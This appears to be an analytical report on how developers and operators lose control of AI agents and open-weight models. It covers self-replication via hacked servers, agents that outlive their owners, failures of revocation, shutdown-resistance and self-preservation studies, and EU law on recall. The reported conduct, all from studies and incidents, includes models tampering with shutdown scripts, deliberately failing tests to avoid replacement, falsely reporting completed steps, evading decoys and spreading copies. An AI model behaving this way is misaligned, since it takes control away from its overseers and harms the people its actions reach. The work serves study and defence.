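The Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model instead. In a separate demonstration, the team gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It spread to three more machines, in the United States, Finland and India, in less than three hours, and each new copy attacked the next target.

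The researchers had made this much easier than it would be on the open internet. Each target had a single simple weakness, chips capable of running the model and no defensive software, and the agents had its address. Air and colleagues think finding suitable, vulnerable servers is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

When researchers tell a model to replicate, they measure its ability to do so, but they cannot show that it would try without being told. According to Air and colleagues, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though measured capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. A high score does mean that a developer can no longer rely on the model being unable to replicate, and that a person could deliberately release an agent that spreads.

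*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) also supports the finding about capability. It describes a self-spreading program, driven by a language model, that researchers released into an isolated test network. Individual attacks often failed, but the copies kept attacking until one succeeded. This result makes the cautious judgement by Uuk and colleagues look dated. They considered only systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they assessed conflicted.

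Meanwhile, AI companies have made replication less important in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic has dropped it from the capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not delay releases.

### How many copies could there be?

In November 2024, METR (2024) described "rogue replication", in which agents that no human or organisation controls earn money, acquire hardware and use it to run more copies of themselves. METR saw no decisive barrier to stop such agents from reaching a scale equivalent to thousands or millions of people. It had expected them to struggle to earn enough, but came to think that even fairly weak agents could find revenue in many areas. According to *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a summary of the argument, METR also thought that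 authorities probably could not practically shut down stealthy groups of agents. METR still gave low priority to setting a test threshold specific to this threat, and focused on measuring general autonomy.

Thousands of copies are much more plausible than millions, judging by the cost of renting chips. Air and colleagues put the price of renting the chip that runs Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or about $9,000 to $18,000 a year for one copy. A thousand copies would cost $9 million to $18 million a year, which a successful criminal group might afford. A million would cost $9 billion to $18 billion a year and need a million chips.

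Agents also have to earn this money, and the little evidence on that suggests they are bad at it. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs. However, four days is a short time to start a business, and the result may not apply to fraud or to later models.

People also disagree about whether the rest of the world could cut agents off from hardware. Governments and cloud companies could probably keep them away from most of the world's AI chips, especially once people knew about the danger and took more care over new supplies. But customers routinely rent servers with eight such chips, and providers would find it hard to refuse every suspicious customer without refusing many honest ones. Both arguments could be right, because thousands of agents could keep running on a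 tiny share of the world's chips.

One copy of the system is enough for the developer to have lost control. The number of copies affects how hard it would be to recover control.

### Customer checks and payment records

If an agent rents a server, the cloud provider is best placed to notice, because it has the account details, payment records and usage logs. Identity checks were among the hardest obstacles for the models in RepliBench, but they may become easier to pass. Moody (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that agents in one of AISI's security tests created fake human identities and used them to manipulate people. An invented name would not get past a provider that checks a passport against a live video, but it might be enough for one that asks only for an email address and a payment.

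Cryptocurrency makes payment records less useful. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software agents that pay for virtual servers with Bitcoin, without needing a bank account, and install copies of themselves there after a person has started the first one. The researchers tested the software on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market, so they did not show that it would survive in the real ones. Cheap virtual servers also usually lack the chips that a large model needs.

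In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large AI training runs by them. The department had not made the rule final when the Biden administration left office in January 2025. An agent with a convincing American identity might have avoided most of the proposed requirements. The reporting requirement would not have covered an agent that rented a few chips to run an existing model.

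Hacking a server creates no new customer to check, so the server's owner has to notice the intrusion. Air and colleagues list possible signs, including large file transfers, unusual chip use and new software for running models. All of these are routine at companies that work with AI, and the agents in Air and colleagues' experiment transferred and installed the model in many different ways. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while the security company Mandiant put the median time for a business to detect an intrusion at ten days. A chain that added one machine an hour would reach 240 machines in ten days.

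A human customer or hacker could also be running a suspicious server, so an investigator would need evidence linking it to the agent, such as a log of the agent opening the account or a copy of the agent's instructions on the server. A developer with complete records of its agents' outside connections could search those records for sign-ups, payments and logins. Without them, the developer would have to wait for a cloud provider or a hacking victim to contact it.

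## Agents that keep running after they should have stopped

An agent can outlast the people responsible for it without copied weights or a hacked server. It can run on an ordinary rented server and send requests to a model through a paid account for as long as the payments go through.

### What persists when the model remembers nothing

A language model keeps no memory from one request to the next. If an agent seems to remember yesterday's work, its software has saved notes in a file and includes them in today's requests. The agent's continuity therefore depends on software and saved notes outside the model.

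| What persists | What happens if someone removes it |
| --- | --- |
| Stored files, such as instructions and notes | The agent loses its goals and history, unless another copy has them |
| Scheduled tasks | The agent does not wake until something else starts it |
| Credentials | The agent can no longer act on the services they open |
| Money, or an account that pays | The agent stops when a bill falls due, unless it can use free services |
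| Access to a model | The agent cannot choose new actions, though simple scripts it has set up keep running |

Suppose a university researcher sets up an agent to answer questions about a dataset, then changes jobs. The agent still runs on a schedule every morning, and the university still pays for the model. The weights are still in the developer's data centre, so the developer could stop the agent by refusing its next request. But the requests look the same as they did when the researcher was reading the answers, so the developer has no reason to refuse.

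If the developer refuses to let its model keep running the agent, the agent's software may be able to switch to another company's model or an open-weight one. The agent then continues with the same files, accounts and tasks.

### The stop test

A simple test of control over an agent is to order it to stop and check whether it does. The operator (the person or company running the agent) revokes its authorisation at time t and allows a period T for the order to take effect. The agent fails the test if any copy of it acts after t + T.

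Suppose an agent has three copies. Copies A and B use credentials that the operator issued. Copy C uses credentials that the agent obtained by signing up for a free hosting account the operator doesn't know about. At 14:00 the operator revokes the credentials it issued and allows ten minutes.

| Copy | Credentials | Last action | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | First set | 14:01 | Pass |
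| B | First set | 14:06 | Pass |
| C | Second set, unknown to the operator | 02:00 the next day | Fail |

Suppose an operator checks the logs at 15:00, finds no action since 14:06 and concludes that the agent has stopped. At 02:00 the next morning, a copy that runs once a day starts work. A single late action proves that the agent failed to stop, but a lack of activity is evidence only about the copies and the period that someone watched. The operator should watch for at least as long as the longest gap in the agent's schedule, and search its past activity for accounts it may have opened. The time allowed for stopping also matters, because a fast agent can do a lot in ten minutes.

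An agent that keeps running after it should have stopped does not mean that the model's developer has lost control. If the agent still calls the developer's model, the developer can cut it off after identifying which account to close. The developer cannot stop the agent if it cannot identify the agent's requests, or if the agent no longer needs the developer's model.

An operator can easily mistake a delivered order for a completed one, even for copies it knows about. Agents often reach their tools through gateways, which are programs that check permissions and may store them for a while. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, set up two receivers that each passed revocation orders to four gateways, then blocked the path between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and saved every order, but its gateways kept accepting the old permission,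 and 112 of 225 calls went through in each of 30 rounds.

The proportion is a result of the layout, because the blocked receiver served half the gateways, so it does not estimate how often orders fail in practice. The same fault also affected a live agent that chose its own next steps. The gateways let through 344 calls after the order, and these made 145 changes to files or databases. When delivery worked normally, the gateways refused all 31 later calls.

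Liu and colleagues therefore declare a revocation complete only if every gateway confirms it and separate records show no further effects. In their eight test cases, a rule that counted a revocation as complete once the order was stored was wrong seven times, and one that relied on the gateways' confirmations alone was wrong five times. Their own rule made no such errors, but it covers only gateways on a fixed list, so it would have missed copy C.

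An agent may also come back after a successful stop. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's current session, from permanent removal of its identity and permissions. An agent whose session has ended may still have a registration that other systems trust.

### Agents without an attentive owner

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing graphs. A maintainer rejected the code, and the agent published a 1,100-word post attacking him. The maintainer's series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the search for whoever was running the agent. While nobody claimed it, the agent kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about its work. Its public activity included a continuous 59-hour stretch, and it published the attack eight hours into that stretch.

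The operator then came forward anonymously, in a statement that the final post in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces. According to the operator, the agent used OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had told it to create and manage its own scheduled reminders, and usually sent it messages of five to ten words. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

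The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack. The agent had been neglected, but until the operator spoke up, outsiders could not tell whether it had been abandoned. The maintainer estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed it and a 5% chance that there was no agent. These are one well-informed person's guesses, since nobody could verify the operator's story.

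The maintainer asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent's GitHub account became inactive. This inactivity is weak evidence that the agent stopped, since the same files could be running elsewhere under another name.

Hugging Face had a similar problem when it was attacked in July. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. In both cases, the agent's owner could have stopped it sooner, but the victim did not know whom to ask.

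### Agents built to run without an owner

Some people want agents that nobody can switch off. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, use that term for an AI system that acquires the resources to sustain itself and needs no continuing human involvement. They describe four levels:

1. A person pays for the agent and can easily stop it.
2. The agent earns enough to cover its costs, but its hosting company can still shut it down.
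3. The agent starts copies on new hosts, so losing one host does not end it.
4. The agent also changes its own code and tactics when conditions change.

At the third level, the agents persist if they start new copies faster than others remove them. If each copy starts another every ten days on average, and hosts remove each copy after 20 days on average, the population doubles about every two weeks. Chance still matters at the beginning. At these rates, a population that starts with one copy has a 50% chance of dying out, while one that starts with ten has only about a one in 1,000 chance.

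This calculation assumes that hosts remove copies one at a time. If all the copies use the same model provider or draw on one wallet, closing one account could stop every copy at once. Qu and colleagues describe designs in which the copies share a wallet with their builder, who can withdraw the money. They expect builders, who want the profits, to adopt such arrangements before fully independent ones. Builders may therefore keep some control for a while.

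Blockchain designs are meant to remove these weak points. Whoever holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money, and no bank can close the account. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes giving agents their own wallets and identities that are "independent of any human operator". Secure hardware could also encrypt a program's memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. An agent running inside it could create a wallet key that no person sees, so not even its builder could take the money back. The machine's owner could still turn off the power, and the agent would still need to run a model, which takes far more computing power than a blockchain can supply.

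Qu and colleagues acknowledged in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent existed. They argue that central control by cloud companies and governments can make such agents rarer but cannot rule them out. This is plausible, although the agents would still have to cover their own costs, which current agents struggle to do.

### Copying the files instead of the weights

An agent can spread without copying the model it runs on. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, points out that about 50 kilobytes of text files define a particular OpenClaw agent and that anyone can download the rest of the software. To replicate, the agent rents a server or signs up for a free one, installs OpenClaw, copies the files and starts the program. The new copy calls a model over the internet, as the original did. The essay credits RepliBench, the UK tests of self-replication, with describing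 this threat first.

Defences against weight theft do not help here. An outbound limit of 100 kilobytes a second could delay the copying of a large model's weights by months, but it would delay these files by only half a second. The copy is also harder to notice because it needs no AI chips of its own and looks like any other small web application.

The essay considers four ways to shut such agents down, each with a weakness:

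- Hosting companies can turn off the servers, but they first have to find them.
- Model providers can refuse the requests, but the agents can disguise them or change provider.
- Financial companies can block cards, but cryptocurrency is harder to block.
- Security researchers can exploit flaws in the agents' software, but its developers keep fixing them.

The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses rather than to a catastrophe, and says that shutting these agents down could be anywhere from simple to very difficult. Model providers are best placed to do it while only a few companies' models can run a long-lived agent. That advantage is already shrinking, since the open-weight Qwen models in Palisade Research's replication experiment could hack servers and install themselves.

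It is less clear whether a copy running on another model is still the same agent. *Persona self-replication experiment*, from April 2026, describes transferring a chatbot's persona to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model, and reports that the original had difficulty telling the copy from itself. A model's opinion is weak evidence that a copy is faithful, but the stop test does not require a faithful copy. If the new program has the old agent's files and credentials and continues its tasks, the operator has not stopped the agent.

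### Agents that resist shutdown

Researchers have also tested whether models interfere with an order to stop. In Palisade Research's best-known experiment, a model had to solve a series of maths problems on a sandboxed computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. The model could let that happen and leave its task unfinished, or tamper with the shutdown script.

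BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a small replication, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini tampered with the shutdown script in 23.4% of Palisade's runs, even though its instructions were to allow the shutdown. BlueDot found a rate of about 15% in 100 runs of its own.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that such results mostly reflect conflicting instructions, because the model is told both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that prevents it from finishing. The team ran a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times under each condition, and counted anything other than immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance.

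| What the instructions said | Immediate compliance |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last two conditions, in 500 runs each. BlueDot found no resistance from o4-mini in 100 runs with similar instructions. All three models in Google DeepMind's study complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the problems.

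This is strong evidence against a robust survival drive in those models, but it does not rule out rare failures. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 300 failures in 100,000 shutdowns. Palisade's clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it, and Google DeepMind confirmed that they worked less well than its own instructions. One commenter on the study replied that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly the worry, because almost any task gives an agent a reason to keep running. An agent that disables a shutdown script fails the stop test even if it does so only to finish its maths. But the explanation that agents resist shutdown to finish tasks does suggest a simple remedy, telling them plainly that stopping comes first.

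Newer models still show related behaviour in more complicated settings. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person left an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, hand its work to a replacement or give up access. The agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

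That headline figure includes agents that protested and then complied. The outcome the person needed did not happen in 70% of the self-preservation cases, or about 18% of all episodes. Most scenarios also differ from a stop order, because the person delegated the decision to the agent and then went silent. Handing the decision back counted as delay, although asking a person to decide is often sensible. This accounted for much of Claude Haiku 5.5's 61% score.

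Conflicting goals explain some of these results too. A coding agent tasked with uninstalling itself and deleting its memory showed self-preservation in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held a clinic's only copy of its notes. Other comparisons are harder to explain this way. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would get them replaced and their weights deleted, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence.

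In 35% of the self-preservation cases, the agent agreed to a step and then did not take it, and in another 9% it falsely reported that it had taken the step. Operators should therefore check for themselves whether an agent has stopped, rather than rely on its reply. Making shutdown happen by default also helps. When the agent had to carry out the step itself, it blocked the outcome in 82% of self-preservation cases, compared with fewer than half when the step was already scheduled.

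Using another agent to enforce the stop may not solve the problem. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports research in which models used deception to try to keep other models from being shut down.

### Finding a persistent agent and its owner

The most direct remedy is to give every agent an identifier. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording which agent it is, who operates it, who authorised it, what it may do and until when. An investigator could then see that an agent's authorisation had expired. But existing identifiers often depend on the operator's honesty. Under Google's A2A protocol, an agent publishes an "Agent Card" describing itself, which a malicious operator can fill with false information. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that no third party vouches for the model behind the agent or how it behaves.

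Expiring credentials can cut off an agent's access even when nobody is looking for the agent. If a key lasts an hour and only the operator's system can renew it, an abandoned agent loses access within an hour of the last renewal. This method fails if the agent can renew the key itself, or if the operator has automated renewal and forgotten about it. Requiring a person to approve each renewal would solve that, but it would be tedious for short-lived keys.

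When agents are required to check in regularly, a missed check-in can warn the operator of a problem, but ordinary network failures also cause missed check-ins. If 1,000 agents check in every hour and one check-in in 1,000 goes missing by accident, the operator would get 24 false alarms a day. Waiting for two misses in a row would nearly eliminate these false alarms if the misses were independent, but would delay real alarms by an hour. A single network outage could still set off hundreds of alarms at once.

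These measures cover only agents that someone has registered. To find others, researchers have set up honeypots, decoy servers that no legitimate user has a reason to enter. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts over about three months and identified eight potential AI agents. They tested whether visitors followed instructions hidden in the server's text and whether they responded at the speed of a language model. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, an account of the same project, reports that seven candidates passed only the first test and one passed both. With so many attempts, a false-alarm rate of one in a million would produce about eight candidates, so only the one that passed both tests is convincing. The count is also too old to show how many such agents there are now.

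Newer decoys can help identify the model and software behind an attack. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built services that require a visitor to name its model and write a short text before receiving what look like valuable passwords. The wording of the text helps identify the model even if the agent gives a false name. Other traps reveal the agent's software, for example by delaying a reply to see how long the agent waits before giving up. The method identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, and the right software out of four 92% of the time.

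These rates apply when the true answer is on the list of candidates, and even then about one identification in ten is wrong. Knowing the model and software also does not reveal who runs the agent or whether its authorisation has ended. Some agents can also avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a hacking agent that recognised 97% of common honeypots when its instructions described what to look for, up from 19%. A neglected agent like MJ Rathbun, which used ordinary websites through its own accounts, might never visit a decoy.

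Ordinary websites can look for patterns in timing and traffic instead. Pasquini and colleagues describe earlier research that distinguished 14 models by the actions and timings a website recorded. Activity that continues for 59 hours is good evidence of automation, but it is poor evidence that an agent has no owner, because many useful programs also run day and night.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent's behaviour to the account behind it. An authorised investigator puts a distinctive phrase, such as an invented reference number, where the agent will read it. The agent's software passes the phrase to the model, and the model provider searches its logs for it within a short period. Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection when the operator does not try to evade it. An evasive operator could rewrite incoming text to remove the phrase, so they also developed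 markers based on features the agent needs for its task, such as a page's subject and layout.

In the MJ Rathbun case, the maintainer could have put such a phrase in a reply on GitHub. Several providers might have had to search their logs for it, but the one whose model read the reply could have found the account and cut it off. If the agent had been running an open-weight model on its own server, no provider would have had a log to search.

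## Open-weight release: control given up

A developer can also give up control of a model on purpose by publishing its weights. In November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its most capable model, on Hugging Face so that anyone could run it independently, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

### The five powers after publication

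After publishing a model's weights, a developer can still observe, change or stop the copies on its own servers, such as those Moonshot uses to offer K3.1 Pro through an API. The table covers the copies that other people download.

| Power | Before publication | After publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Locate | The developer knows which servers hold the weights | Weakens: the developer can see download counts and may recognise its model behind a public service |
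| Observe | The developer can log and monitor every request | Ends at once |
| Restrict | The developer can filter requests and close accounts | Survives mostly on paper, in the licence |
| Change | One update reaches every user | Weakens: the developer can only offer a new version |
| Stop | The developer can shut down every copy | Ends at once |

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of them when the first download finishes. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. At one byte per parameter and one gigabyte per second, the weights would take 47 minutes to download, so a developer that published such a model by mistake would have a little time to take it down. A model with eight billion parameters would take eight seconds to download.

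A licence can forbid certain uses. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) shows that licences allowing any use are in decline on Hugging Face, mainly because licences with acceptable-use policies are replacing them. These policies have some force against established companies, which the developer can sue, but it first has to discover the breach, and it can no longer observe what users do. The developer can also publish filters alongside the model, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially disable them.

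A model's size affects who gains the powers that the developer loses. At one byte per parameter, K3.1 Pro would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so most people will use it through a hosting company, which can observe and stop the copies it runs. Small models fit on a single machine and are much more popular. Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that models with fewer than ten billion parameters accounted for about three quarters of the downloads they tracked.

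### Why safety updates do not reach existing copies

The software that runs a downloaded model could check for updates from the developer, but the user could turn that off.

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o, which ran on OpenAI's servers, had made the model excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because it had no way to replace the copies people had already downloaded.

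Even if most users install an update, the copies left unchanged may be the ones the developer most needed to change. Suppose 1,000 organisations run an open-weight model, and the developer publishes a version that refuses to help with fraud. If 950 switch within a month, the other 50 probably include forgotten servers and anyone who was using the model for fraud.

A fix to the original model does not carry over to modified versions, whose makers would have to redo their changes on the fixed model. Taking down the original does not remove the modified versions. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face from which someone had deliberately removed the safeguards. Other people had repackaged these into 8,164 compressed copies that are easier to run. An account that uploaded 936 of these copies has since disappeared from the site along with its models,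 leaving more than 7,000 copies.

Hosts could remove more of these models than they do. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used a different method and found 11,598 models without safeguards. It reports that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of them as breaking its content policy.

### Counting downloads and derivatives

Download counts are a poor substitute for a list of copies. Hugging Face counts any request to the server holding a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that fetches it once and installs it on 1,000 servers adds only one. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems and add that people download models from other sites. They give two totals for downloads up to March 2026, more than 3 billion in one passage and 2.04 billion in another.

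Lambert and Brand count derivatives, which are models built from other models, using a tag that names the parent model. They leave out derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that were only repackaged for home computers. These exclusions make sense for measuring a developer's influence, but the repackaged copies are the ones that keep a model available after a takedown. An investigator measuring how far a model has spread would need to include those copies.

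Tags can also be missing or false. Researchers can compare the weights of two models to see whether one descends from the other, but Casper and colleagues estimate that covering all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Current methods also do not handle models merged from several parents. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that 7% of downloads went to models that people had modified in two or more rounds, and each round makes the history harder to trace.

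### How well safeguards survive modification

A developer cannot intervene after it publishes a model's weights, so it can rely only on safeguards built into them. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but other people can undo this by training it further.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of modification in *TamperBench*. For every model, at least one kind removed much of its tendency to refuse while lowering its score on a test of general ability by no more than 10%. On a scale from 0 to 1 for compliance with harmful requests, every model's worst score was above 0.74, including the five models that other researchers had hardened against modification. These are worst cases, because the team tried 40 settings for each combination of model and modification and kept the most harmful one. But a malicious user can also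 keep trying, and Casper and colleagues note that an attempt may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed material related to biological threats from the data used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens. According to Casper and colleagues, other defences survive only several hundred steps when outsiders test them.

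Filtering has limits too. Casper and colleagues report that a model could still answer questions on a filtered-out subject when given a relevant textbook or paper. Filtering also seems to work better for whole fields of science than for general behaviour such as toxicity. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills.

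### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the last point of control

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, and traced this to security material in the training data and security tasks in a later stage of training. The company removed both before the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then used an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws to compare the released model with a version trained without these cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives both scores and those of two other open models.

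| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Their effect may not last. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so the cuts could not remove what K3 had already learned. *Deep Ignorance* succeeded by filtering the earliest stage of training. Someone with suitable data could also restore some of the training that Moonshot left out.

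Moonshot's last chance to act was before it published the weights. It launched the model through its own apps and API on October 23, 2026, and promised the weights by November 4. For those 12 days it had all five powers, and could have watched how people used the model, retrained it or cancelled the release. Casper and colleagues recommend staged releases like this one, but found no mention of them in the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open models of 2025.

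Outside testing is also most useful before a model's weights are published. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined K3 in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared four days before the weights were due. The institutes found that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, but that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Four days is enough time to postpone a release, but probably not to retrain a model and test it again.

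Moonshot justified publishing K3.1 Pro by saying it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). By its account, the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This compares only the models' skill. A criminal using a closed model also has to get past its provider's monitoring, while nobody monitors a private copy of K3.1 Pro. However, DeepSeek's open model scored higher on the same test, so withholding K3.1 Pro would not have kept this level of skill out of criminals' hands.

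A developer that wants to keep some control can publish only part of a model. Casper and colleagues describe designs in which users run some of a model's layers and the developer runs the rest. Users then need the developer for every answer, so the developer can still stop the model. These designs are slower, and outsiders may be able to reconstruct the missing layers.

### Recall, withdrawal and modification in EU law

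The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model, usually its developer, to withdraw or recall the model. The Act defines withdrawal of an AI system as a measure "aiming to prevent" a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market, and recall as one aiming to get the system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable its use.

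If the Commission required Moonshot to withdraw K3.1 Pro, the company could delete its page and ask Hugging Face to remove other copies, which would at least slow new downloads. A recall would achieve less, because Moonshot could ask users to delete the model but could not make them. The definition of a recall covers measures "aiming" at a result, so such a request might count as one even if thousands of copies kept running. The Act also does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so a recall might not cover a hobbyist's copy.

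Someone who modifies a model can become its provider and take on a provider's duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for others.

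Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation than the threshold for becoming the model's provider. At $2 an hour, $20 rents a chip for ten hours. At 400 trillion operations a second, the chip would perform about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations in that time. The threshold for a model trained with 10²⁵ operations is more than 200,000 times higher. A person who removes the safeguards would therefore almost never become the provider, even though this small change might matter more for safety than a large one, such as teaching the model Finnish.

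The Act also exempts some open models from part of its rules. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The developer does not have to prepare certain technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

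According to the guidelines, a model does not qualify for the exemption if its developer charges for it or limits it to non-commercial use, although narrow and proportionate safety restrictions are allowed. A developer that writes a strict licence to keep some formal control may therefore lose the exemption. Models that pose systemic risk cannot qualify under any licence, and the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. The developers of the most capable open models therefore have to assess and reduce risks as their closed competitors do, but they have to do most of this before publication.

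### The case for giving up control

Many users want a model that its developer cannot take back. A hospital with its own copy can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or has to stop serving the hospital's country. The hospital still needs chips, and for a model as large as K3.1 Pro it would probably need a hosting company, but it could choose among several. Users cannot have this independence if the developer keeps an effective way to recall the model, because a developer that could disable a dangerous copy could also disable the hospital's.

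Open weights also allow outside scrutiny. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Anyone can examine published weights without permission, whereas companies set the terms on which evaluators can access closed models, as in METR's study of rogue deployments. However, weights alone reveal little about how a developer trained and tested a model, so Casper and colleagues want developers to be open about their methods and evaluations too.

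The argument about security is more contested. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders outnumber attackers, have more chips, and can use AI to check their software before releasing it. Saxe accepts that attackers can remove an open model's safety training and train it further for attacks, but still wants American companies to release more open models.

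In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsiders an earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Mythos, a model known for its hacking ability, had been released with open weights in April 2026. After a wave of serious software vulnerabilities in October, Lambert largely stands by the claim but is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" was the right word. Lambert also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

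The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that open models' hacking skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Defenders also get some lasting benefits, because the flaws they fix usually stay fixed. The balance of risk and benefit depends on how quickly organisations install the fixes, and a hospital with old equipment may take years.

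### Does release count as loss of control?

These benefits are reasons to publish a model, but they do not show that the developer still controls it. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* observes that people can use and modify open-weight models without the original developer's oversight or control. The developer can no longer stop, list or change the downloaded copies. If a thief had put the same files on the same computers, the developer would have lost control of them under the criterion for copied weights.

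There are good reasons not to call open-weight release loss of control. The developer acted deliberately and lawfully, and each user may have full control of their own copy. A company can't stop a car it has sold either, but we don't say it has lost control of the car. Counting every release would also make incident reports useless, because officials would receive reports on the about two million models hosted on Hugging Face and learn little that was not already public.

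But a developer can lose control of a model through its own deliberate decision. If a dangerous fault turns up in a published model, the copies are just as hard to find whether or not the developer agreed to the release. The argument about incident reports is stronger, but it only shows that a release should not trigger an alarm. An official still needs to know that the developer can no longer stop the model.

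A middle position is that release transfers control, and that control is lost only when no user controls a copy. This position gives sensible results in most cases.

| Situation | Who can stop the copy | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A hospital runs the model on its own server | The hospital | Transfer |
| A criminal uses the model for fraud | The criminal | Transfer, followed by misuse |
| A user forgets an agent on a rented server | The user, or the hosting company | Transfer, but at risk of becoming a loss |
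| An agent copies the model to a hacked server without anyone's knowledge | Nobody, until someone finds it | Loss |

Palisade Research's replication experiment suggests that the last case is possible. The middle position is right that this case differs from fraud, where the police have a person to arrest.

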